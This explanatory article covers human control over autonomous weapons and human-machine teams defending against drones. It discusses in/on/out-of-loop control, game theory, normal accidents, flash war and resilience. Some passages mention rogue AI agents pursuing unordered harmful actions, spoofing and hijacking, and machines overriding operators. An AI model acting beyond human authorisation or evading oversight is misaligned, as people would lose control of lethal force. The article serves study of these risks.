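# Human-machine teams and human control against unpredictable autonomous threats

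## Autonomous threats, human-machine teams and human control: the basic terms

Human-machine teaming is the military and research term for people and partly autonomous machines doing a job together. Armed forces are interested in it partly because they expect to face drones that navigate and pick targets without an operator, weapons that malfunction or fall under an enemy's control, and software that attacks computer networks. A person alone may be too slow to counter these threats and unable to predict what they will do next. Another machine may be fast enough, but somebody then has to remain in charge of what it shoots at. Soldiers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much control people can and should keep over such a machine.

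On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones flew at Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, without transmitting radio signals. One exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found cameras, no antennas, and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The minicomputer held terrain images for keeping the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of object it could recognise and attack. The specialists concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station and had left the final choice of target to the drone. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's makers had trained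 it to recognise propane tanks. It never reached one, because it failed to get round a building and blew up nearby. This account comes from one side in the war, and the photographs in the New York Times show the remains of other drones, not this one.

A crew defending against a remotely piloted drone can get warning by detecting its radio link, and can then jam the link. A drone without an antenna has no such link, so the crew has to see the drone and shoot it. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) had warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might slip past conventional drone detectors.

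Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret that shoots down drones with a heavy machine gun, and more than twelve of them now guard Kyiv. According to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government, radar passes a track to the turret and a camera picks up the target. Software then works out the drone's speed and path, allows for wind and calculates how far ahead of the drone to aim. The operator watches the process. In *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, Ayobami (2026) reported that an air force spokesman put the turret's reach at "about one kilometre plus" in good conditions and at a suitable angle.

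Sky Sentinel's reported successes in Kyiv include some against the jet-powered Geran, a different and faster aircraft, so using it against the Zaporizhzhia group is a hypothetical scenario. In that scenario, the crew would see six drones approaching without a radio signal. It would not know what the drones were looking for, whether one would turn away at the last moment, or whether a building would confuse one and send it into the street. Such a drone is an *unpredictable autonomous threat*, meaning a hostile, hijacked or malfunctioning machine that acts without an operator and whose next action the defender cannot reliably foresee.

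### Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

An automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. For example, a landmine explodes when enough weight presses on its plate, whoever is standing there.

The most widely used definitions of the other two terms come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions by itself, such as tracking, timing the shot or homing in at the end. Many attack drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous in this sense, because the pilot picks a target and machine vision then locks on for the last part of the flight. Meduza notes that this was the only large-scale use of machine vision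 in the war until the summer of 2026.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. The definition doesn't require AI. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that went into production in 1978, could already detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, so it meets the definition as fully as a drone with a neural network does. Many people would call Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous, but the difference is a matter of degree. A landmine measures one quantity, while Phalanx has to determine whether a moving object is a threat, and a Molniya drone has to determine whether a patch of a camera image is a propane tank.

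The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is defined more sharply, but the Zaporizhzhia drone is still hard to classify. An operator chose the petrol station, so if the station was the target, one could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because it only homed in on it. The American definitions suggest that the drone was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank its camera found. Under those definitions, an operator who specifies only a general class of objects, such as "propane tanks", has not selected a target, so the drone would have made the selection itself.

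### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is *in the loop* when each engagement needs that person's approval, as with the lock-on drones, whose pilot must pick the target. A person is *on the loop* when they can watch the weapon work and stop it, as a ship's crew can with a Phalanx in automatic mode. People are *out of the loop* when they take no part once the system is active, as with the Molniya, which has no antenna and so cannot receive an order to turn back. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That phrase covers only what happens after launch, and people still chose the city, loaded the images and launched the drone.

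Real systems can be hard to classify. On 5 October 2026 the Ukrainian air force's spokesman told the news agency AFP that the Kyiv turrets use AI "to eliminate the human factor". *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) quotes him, in translation, as saying on television the same day that AI "has eliminated human error". These may be two renderings of one Ukrainian phrase, but in English the first suggests a gun that fires without a person and the second a gun that aims better than a person does. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator "simply monitors", which fits either reading. The turret has a person in the loop if the operator has to order each burst, and a person on the loop if the operator can only call a halt.

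The US directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them are exempt from this review when they fire at objects rather than people and the attack is time-critical or a *saturation attack*, one with more simultaneous targets than the defence can handle one by one. Ukraine faces the kind of pressure behind this exemption. By UNITED24 Media's count, Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, under which people should have enough understanding, time and power over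 a weapon for its use of force to be their decision.

### Teams and tools

Whether a person is in or on the loop is a question of authority, separate from how people and machines divide the work as a team. A human-machine team consists of people and partly autonomous machines that share a task and depend on each other's actions to complete it. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, by a committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, defines a team by this mutual dependence. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not teammates because they have no role of their own to coordinate with the soldier's. Several people who each report separately to an officer and wait for orders are not a team either.

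By this test a hand-aimed machine gun is a tool. Sky Sentinel is harder to classify. It has some autonomy, and the operator depends on it for the aim, but the turret may depend on the operator only for permission. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, would clearly count it as human-machine teaming. Their definition requires a human, a machine with some agency, an interaction and an interface, and they want the Pentagon to include software with no physical form. Their standard example is the "loyal wingman", a relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a fighter and takes tasks from the fighter's pilot. Academic usage is finer-grained. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, ranks mere interaction through an interface low on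 both collaboration and machine autonomy. It ranks human-machine teaming high on collaboration but only low to medium on autonomy, and reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for cases where both are high.

Some researchers reject the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what the machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person. The National Academies committee partly agrees. It found that the AI of its day fell well short of a good teammate, and it stresses that calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. It keeps the word because it wants designers to aim at what good teams do, such as backing each other up when conditions change, and it notes that armies have long worked with dogs and birds. The disagreement is partly about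 words, but a crew that thinks of its turret as a colleague may check it less. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough *automation bias*.

Plans for human-machine teams often refer to *context-aware AI*, which is built to notice when its situation has changed and to adjust its behaviour or alert its human partners. The US directive requires a simple version of this. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or ask the operator.

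*Resilience* is a system's capacity to keep working, recover or adapt when something happens that its designers did not foresee. A turret that shoots well in fog because its engineers planned for fog is reliable, but that does not make it resilient. Ukraine's air defence as a whole showed some resilience in 2026. Interceptor drones had been bringing down most of Russia's slower drones, but jet-powered drones outran most of the interceptors, and the turrets filled part of the gap.

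### Four kinds of threat

Drones and missiles that guide themselves to a target are the most familiar kind, and much of their autonomy concerns the route rather than the target. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that Russia has fitted Geran drones with stored map imagery so that jamming satellite navigation does less to stop them. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces the idea to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. A drone is an autonomous weapon in the sense above if it chooses what to hit when it arrives, but not if it only steers by pictures to coordinates a person has chosen. A drone that chooses its own target is much harder for the defender to predict.

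A coordinated swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves, so that the loss of one changes what the others do. News reports often call any large group of drones a swarm. The Zaporizhzhia group probably does not qualify, since drones that transmit nothing have no obvious way to coordinate in flight. Russia launched them in waves, and a launch schedule is enough to saturate a defence. A true swarm would add a difficulty, because its behaviour depends on how its drones interact, and an observer cannot see that by watching any one of them.

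The defender's own systems can also become the threat. The US directive defines "failure" broadly to include coding errors, operator mistakes and unanticipated situations, as well as enemy hacking, jamming, decoys and *spoofing* (feeding false signals to a sensor). A crew whose gun has just swung towards the wrong object may be unable to tell whether the cause is an accident or an attack. In Kyiv, the turrets stand close to bridges, power and water facilities and homes. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), an air force reserve officer says that the danger to residents comes from falling debris and that the guns fire only into the air at moving targets, but that assurance depends on the turrets working as designed.

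An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task of many steps by itself. Some AI agents attack computer networks, and these have no airframe. A state or a criminal may have ordered the attack. An agent pursuing harmful actions that no person or state has ordered is usually called *rogue AI*. The US directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so its rules on testing, supervision and senior approval do not apply to agents that attack networks. The vocabulary of loops and teams still fits these agents fairly well, but range, line of sight and the number of rounds left do not apply to them.

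### Who is arguing, and from what evidence

Armed forces mostly want to know whether teaming works. Nurkin and Siegel list the benefits they hope for, which are faster and better-informed decisions, longer reach, fewer people in danger and lower costs. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask whether the operator on the loop can in practice notice a fault and step in. Lawyers ask whether a weapon can comply with the law of war, and who is accountable when it kills the wrong person.

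Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask where the limits should lie. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, according to *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by the Uruguayan newspaper El País, though some experts hold that such weapons are safer. The question can look different to people in a country under attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* sets ethics against survival, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Critics of military technology study such arguments, asking who gains when officials and manufacturers describe a threat as autonomous and unstoppable, and what that description is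 used to justify.

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions:

- Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for instance whether a warning light makes operators quicker to spot a fault. The participants know that nobody will die. Chen and colleagues note that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review of human-autonomy teaming took place in laboratories and say little about real settings.
- Wargames and tabletop exercises bring out how commanders reason under pressure, but the organisers decide beforehand how the machines will behave.
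- Accident investigations reconstruct real decisions in detail, often minute by minute. They begin only after something has gone badly wrong, so they cannot tell how often the same arrangement worked.
- Field observation covers real weapons against real opponents. In wartime most of it comes from one of the parties, as the findings from Zaporizhzhia do.
- Incident reports on AI agents record behaviour that nobody staged, though the author is often the company that built the agent.
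- Critical analysis of texts can trace how a threat came to look urgent and whose interests that served. It cannot establish whether the threat is real.

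## Theory: why an opponent's machine is hard to predict and how little time that leaves

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability roughly as the ability to say what a machine will do next, whether it acts correctly or makes a mistake. A drone that does exactly what its makers wanted can therefore still surprise the crew below. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks people use the word "unpredictable" too loosely. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that a complex machine may behave predictably under most conditions, but nobody can be sure under which conditions it will stop doing so. Even the machine's owner faces this uncertainty. A defender is worse off because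 they neither built nor tested the machine, and their opponent wants to be misread.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

At least six things can make a hostile machine hard to foresee, and more data or testing helps with only some of them.

A network trained to recognise objects in pictures may do almost anything when a scene differs enough from those pictures. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), the system may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Adding data from more seasons, cities and kinds of smoke helps a good deal, but it cannot remove every surprise. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that conditions in war differ so much from those in testing that some failures are certain to occur and impossible to anticipate. Testing can miss the effects of even a well-known condition. In 2007 eight American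 F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). No test had revealed how crossing the line would affect the software.

Learned behaviour is opaque because nobody wrote the rules by which a neural network classifies an image, so nobody can read them. Scharre describes an experiment in which networks identified what people would call static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The networks were usually accurate, but they made errors that no person would have thought to guard against. Testing can show how a network behaves without explaining why. A defender who captures a working drone can test the enemy's network by showing it thousands of pictures and recording what it would attack.

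An attacker can choose each drone's altitude or route at random. Defenders can then estimate the odds of each choice from past flights, but no number of observed flights will tell them which altitude or route the next drone will take.

When the enemy is using deception, more data of the same kind can make matters worse. If an attacker flies ten raids along the river so that the defender will move the guns there, an eleventh only strengthens the defender's false belief. A second source of information that the enemy cannot easily fake is more useful, and so is reasoning about what the enemy believes. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, discusses this reasoning as "higher-order estimates", meaning estimates of the other side's estimates, and so on without end. In practice a few levels may be enough, since recent studies suggest that the deeper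 ones stop affecting the choice of action.

*Malfunction or hijacking.* Testing removes many faults but rarely all. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and says rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would carry 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Security testing closes only the holes that testers find, which leaves others for an intruder to look for. Once an intruder has control, the machine's past behavior is a poor guide to what it will do, because somebody else is choosing its actions.

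*Two adaptive systems reacting to each other.* Each side's system changes in response to the other's, so testing either one alone misses their interaction. The opponent's system is unavailable for trials, and a simulated substitute is only as accurate as the guesses used to build it. When both sides' options are few and known, game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, gives an exact answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, considers interactions between opposing military systems "impossible to model", which is too strong for these simple cases.

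### A game with two altitudes

Suppose a defender has to set a battery of guns for a low or a high approach before the drones come into view. The attacker has to program the drones to come in low or high, and neither side sees the other's choice. With invented figures, the chance of shooting down a drone is:

| | Attack low | Attack high |
|---|---|---|
| **Guns set low** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Guns set high** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

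The attacker can exploit any fixed setting of the guns. If they always point low, the attacker learns to fly high, and the defender hits 40% of the drones. If they always point high, the attacker flies low, and the defender hits 30%. The defender does better by choosing between high and low at random, with odds set so that the attacker gains nothing by favoring either height.

Let *p* be the probability that the defender sets the guns low. The defender's chance of success against a low attack is 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.6*p*. The chance against a high attack is 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.4*p*. The attacker will pick the attack that gives the defender the smaller chance, so the defender wants the two chances to be equal. They are equal at *p* = 0.5, where both are 0.6.

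The attacker reasons in the same way. Let *q* be the probability of flying low. Guns set low succeed with probability 0.4 + 0.5*q*, and guns set high with probability 0.8 − 0.5*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.4, where both are again 0.6. So the defender sets the guns low half the time, the attacker flies low 40% of the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, and 0.6 the value of the game.

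Neither side can predict the other's next move, but both can calculate that the defence will stop 60% of drones on average. If forty drones all come in at one altitude on a given night, the expected number shot down is 36, 16, 12 or 32, depending on which cell of the table matches the two sides' choices. The average settles at 24 a night only over many such nights.

The game also shows what goes wrong when a defender assumes that an opponent won't react to the defender's choices, a mistake that *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* calls the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". A defender who studies the records will find that 40% of attacks come in low. At that frequency both gun settings succeed 60% of the time, so the defender sees no reason to keep switching and leaves the guns high. The attacker notices and sends every attack low, and interceptions fall to 30%. Many machine-learning systems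 are vulnerable to this mistake because their designers built them to optimise against a passive environment.

If better sensors let the defender see the altitude in time to set the guns, the attacker's best choice would be to fly high, and the defence would stop 80% of the drones. Seeing the altitude early is worth 20 percentage points in this example, more than better mixing could add. The calculation assumes that both sides know the table. It doesn't cover a malfunctioning drone, which has no goal, or a drone that does something nobody listed.

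### A time budget

Suppose that forty drones approach together at 50 metres per second and radar detects them 5 kilometres away. They arrive in 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 seconds. If one person must approve each engagement and takes 8 seconds each time, that person can approve twelve before the drones arrive, which leaves twenty-eight with no decision made. These figures are illustrative too, and they favour the defender because they leave out the time needed for aiming, firing and dealing with doubtful tracks.

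| Arrangement | Working | Drones cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one drone at a time | 100 s ÷ 8 s | 12 |
| The same, with drones twice as fast | 50 s ÷ 8 s | 6 |
| The same, with detection at 10 km | 200 s ÷ 8 s | 25 |
| Four people, ten drones each | 10 × 8 s = 80 s | 40 |
| Batches of five, 12 s per batch | 8 × 12 s = 96 s | 40 |
| Pre-set limits cover thirty drones, a person approves ten | 10 × 8 s = 80 s | 40 |

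Clearing all forty drones one by one would take 320 seconds, so the defender would have to detect them at 16 kilometres, which is difficult with small, low-flying aircraft that transmit nothing. Clearing them in batches of five would leave 2.4 seconds of attention for each drone, and a friendly aircraft that had strayed into the group might be brought down with the others.

Pre-set limits let an officer decide earlier, at a calmer moment. The officer might allow the guns to fire by themselves over the river for the next ten minutes at anything of a certain size and speed, but require individual approval to fire at drones near housing. Where the guns fire by themselves, the officer has judged a class of targets without knowing what will fly into the zone.

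The operator may not be the bottleneck. A drone at this speed crosses Sky Sentinel's range of roughly a kilometre in 20 seconds, so a single turret facing all forty drones at once would have half a second for each. Adding turrets might save the drones' target, but removing the operator would not.

### From speed to autonomy

Sums like these are the core of the case for taking people out of the loop. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, present it in a strong form. Their argument has roughly four steps:

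1. Machines allow an attacker to send more threats, and faster ones, than people can judge one at a time.
2. A defence that waits for people will lose to one that does not.
3. Each side knows this about the other, so each automates for fear of being the slower.
4. People move from approving shots to supervising, and from supervising to holding an off switch, until the system is "always on".

They compare combat between machines to an unarmed fight, in which the fighters first size each other up and then strike by reflex, because anyone who stops to think in the second phase gets hit. They expect AI also to take over the sizing up as it improves, and they see nothing short of a treaty that would stop this. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if competitors adopt "Terminators" whose decisions are worse but faster. Scharre repeated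 the question in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

The first step holds for missiles and rockets. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. For propeller drones, whether the step holds depends on the detection range and the number of operators, as the table shows.

The inference that the slower side loses is weaker, because it assumes that the fast decision is usually right. Much military writing on speed draws on the American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that Boyd put most emphasis on orienting, which is making sense of what one sees in the light of experience and context, though readers commonly take him to mean that whoever completes the loop faster wins. If a fast system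 misreads the situation, it takes the wrong action sooner. People can do most of the orienting beforehand for a gun covering closed airspace during a drone raid, but not for a crisis between two states.

The race in the third step is real, but the weapon's speed sets the defender's deadline. Even if an enemy computer chooses a target in a millisecond, its drone will still need 100 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. Racing to decide faster makes sense where acting takes almost no time, as in attacks on computer networks.

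A person who can't approve every shot may still be able to supervise. Scharre points out that homing missiles already steer themselves, so having a person authorise only the targets adds little delay in many uses. Feldman and colleagues raise the serious objection that automation bias may leave that person supervising in name only. Experiments and accident records can test whether this happens.

The argument supports autonomy almost only for defence against objects. In the 8 seconds that an approval takes, a drone covers 400 metres but a person running at 5 metres per second covers only 40, so there is little to gain from letting a gun choose human targets by itself. Scharre calls the military use of such weapons "questionable, at best". An attacker usually chooses when to strike, so it has no comparable deadline. The main case for fully autonomous attack weapons is that the enemy may jam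 the radio link, and that argument has to be justified separately.

The argument from speed works best for weapons that protect a place against incoming uncrewed objects, for a limited time, with somebody near enough to shut them off. The legal exceptions for saturation attacks have similar limits. Some cases are harder to classify. Even an attacker faces a deadline when a mobile missile launcher is about to fire, and an incoming aircraft may have a crew.

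### Normal accidents and organisations that avoid them

An operator who has to approve each shot slows the defence down, but also keeps one mistake from leading straight to the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such delays matter in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful everyone is. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads directly to the next, with little time or opportunity to step in.

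His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which partly melted down in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then opened, as it should, but stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

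Perrow also saw a dilemma in running such a system. Its tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult, but its complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who can see what is going wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this dilemma to AI: decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

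*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Matthijs Maas's argument that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is opaque, it interacts quickly, its designers have goals besides safety, and they are racing each other. Scharre adds two reasons specific to weapons. Weapons, unlike power stations, have an enemy looking for their weak points. Identical machines also share their flaws, so a fault in one turret's software is probably in every other turret of that type, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

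Perrow's theory gives no rate for the accidents it treats as inevitable. If an automatic gun wrongly fired on something once in 10,000 engagements, one engagement for each of the 63,000 drones that Russia launched in the first nine months of 2026 would result in about six wrong shots. Whether six is too many depends on what the guns hit and on how many drones would otherwise have got through.

Another group of researchers, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid, and called the successful ones *high-reliability organisations*. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits these organisations share. Members treat a quiet period as a sign that they may be missing something. They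 distrust simple explanations, always keep a few people fully aware of what is going on, practise improvising, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt the work.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, draws three lessons for AI. Designers should build AI that supports these habits, for example by monitoring its own behaviour for anomalies and passing problems to the right person. Nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. And the AI should monitor the team for overconfidence and fatigue, and have the power to halt operations.

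The second lesson is the most demanding. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, with 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich can imagine an organisation checking every alarm carefully, but not an officer doing so during a gunfight. A gun crew with 100 seconds is in a situation more like the officer's, unless it has done most of its checking before the raid. The proposed power to halt also suits air defence badly, because stopping a production line is usually safe, but stopping a gun while drones are overhead leaves people undefended.

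In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding objects that both theories start too late, when the weapon is already in service. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists understood the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system that long. The developers knew too little about how soldiers used the software, so a better culture in the battery would not have fixed the fault.

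### Flash war

Scharre's larger worry is a *flash war*, in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. He compares it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon a fund manager's program was selling a very large number of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. It set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading programs and others bought the first contracts. Volume rose, and the program responded by selling more, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), which summarises the regulators' report. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about a trillion dollars in market value. Researchers still dispute how much the program mattered, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader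 with manipulating the market.

The way the crash ended bears on war because a five-second pause was enough to break the loop without removing what had helped to start it. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism paused E-Mini trading, and for five seconds traders could enter or cancel orders but not complete them. IFM (2011) places the pause exactly at the day's low. Prices then steadied, although FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program went on selling for about another six minutes.

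The stock market analogy understates the danger in two respects. War has no exchange that can pause both sides, as Scharre stresses in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Share prices also recovered much of their loss within the hour, but deaths cannot be reversed.

In other ways, the comparison with trading programs overstates the danger. Trading programs all react to the same prices and can act again at once, but guns run out of ammunition and drones take time to fly. At 50 metres per second, a retaliatory drone needs more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. A turret that shoots down drones over its own city doesn't trigger an automatic reply unless somebody has connected one. The feedback loop needs automated systems on both sides that attack in response to the other's defensive moves. That is easier to imagine between patrolling ships or aircraft in a tense period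 than over Kyiv, and easiest in computer networks. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with Scharre draws the same contrast between physical war, which logistics slow down, and cyberwar, which already moves at machine speed.

Scharre would use people as a circuit breaker, requiring a human decision before each engagement so that one error does not lead to another. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania doubts that this is enough. If only one side keeps a person in the loop, it may delay escalation but not prevent it, because nothing requires the other side to stop its machines.

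## Design proposals: resilient teams and context-aware AI

Because testing cannot reveal every failure, several engineers and theorists have asked how human-machine teams can keep working when something unplanned happens. Their proposals include theories, checklists for designers and one mathematical proof. Few have been tested with people and weapons.

### Four meanings of resilience

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorted the many uses of the word "resilience" into four. David Woods is an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people cope with surprises in hospitals, spaceflight and other risky work. Each of his meanings asks something different of a gun crew in a drone raid:

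- *Rebound* is a return to normal after damage. A crew whose turret takes a hit needs a spare, a repair team and somebody to cover the gap in the meantime.
- *Robustness* is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers have already modelled. The crew needs a turret that still aims well in wind and fog.
- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. If drones come from a side that no turret covers, somebody has to think of putting machine guns on pickup trucks, and needs the authority to do it.
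- *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to go on adapting for years. An air force needs engineers, money and habits that let it replace its turrets when the next kind of drone outruns them.

Woods (2018) is most interested in a system's ability to stretch. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* contrasts this ability with brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance at the edge of what a system can handle. The key measure is remaining capacity. For example, an operator who can approve twelve drones in 100 seconds and has ten on the screen may have a perfect record but room for only two more. Woods would compare those two spare approvals with the number of drones likely to come next. A team with no spare capacity is *saturated*, and the next surprise may cause it to fail.

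He describes three ways in which teams break down. A team may fall further behind as problems pile up, as when drones arrive faster than the crew can clear them. Groups may work at cross-purposes, as when two turrets each take the nearest drone and nobody covers the gap between them. Or a team may stick to an old plan, like the defender in the altitude game who left the guns set high after the attacker had switched to flying low.

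Woods's evidence comes from case studies, such as emergency departments coping with mass casualties and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A researcher usually knows the outcome of a case before judging how resilient the team was, which risks circular reasoning. A better test would be to measure the spare capacity of many crews before a raid and see which ones collapse.

Improving one of the four kinds of resilience can also weaken another. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power lines. Composite poles survive storms better than wooden ones, but they cost more and make recovery harder once they fall. A heavily armoured turret would probably have the same drawback.

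### Adapting between engagements

West, Keene and colleagues, a group that includes Australian army officers, focus more on what happens after a raid. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (*Australian Army Journal*), they want armies to be able to modify their machines between engagements. By "resilience" they mean only what Woods calls rebound, and they warn that a unit that merely recovers may repeat its failure. Their "tactical adaptability" is closer to Woods's sustained adaptability, but with a deadline of one to three days. They consider it unrealistic for machines to adapt during contact with the enemy. If they are right, people have to do most of the improvising while the drones are in the air.

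The article describes three cases. US Marines in an exercise got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. In 2022, Russian camouflage confused the object recognition in Ukrainian drones, and soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained it within days. In a NATO exercise, technicians refitted jammed ground robots overnight with different radios and an optical link. The drone and robot cases show that quick adaptation is possible, but the Marine case shows only that it is needed. West and colleagues predict that retraining the surveillance system would have defeated the Marines' tricks the next day, but they don't report that anyone tried this.

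Soldiers and technicians improvised these fixes locally. West and colleagues fear that this will leave units with mismatched, unchecked software. They propose a standing unit that would have pre-approved limits on what it may change and would test each change in a simulator first. Electronic warfare units already update aircraft with new radar signatures in a similar way. For ground robots and drones, the article says, adaptation is "not yet viable at scale".

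Fast retraining also gives the enemy a new opening for deception, since an attacker can fly some drones purely to mislead tomorrow's software.

### Shared context

A crew can improvise only if it knows something has changed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) argue that a machine should alert its human partners to such changes. They use "context" for roughly what soldiers call situational awareness. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car detected her 6 seconds before impact and selected emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, but that function was not operational. The human operator took the wheel less than a second before impact and braked a second after it. Lawless and colleagues think the car could have warned the operator almost 5 seconds earlier.

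Going by their own figures, the gain would probably be smaller. The car detected an object 6 seconds before impact but determined only at 1.3 seconds that it had to brake hard. A warning at that point would have gained the operator little more than a second at most. To gain 5 seconds, the car would have to report objects before determining whether they were hazards, and the operator would get many false warnings.

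The second, more radical proposal is to let a machine take over when its human partner fails. A machine trained as part of a team could do this because it has learned what the partner is supposed to do. Lawless and colleagues mention trains that exceed a safe speed and the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. They also mention fighter aircraft that take over when the pilot blacks out, a system that was already entering service in 2019.

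The machines in these examples need little judgement because levelling off or braking is nearly always safe. A gun turret has no equally safe option. If its operator is unconscious, it can fire without approval or let drones through, and either may kill somebody. Passing the controls to another person first would be safer. The turret also has to infer from the operator's silence that they are unconscious, so an enemy could cause it to take over by jamming the link to the operator's console.

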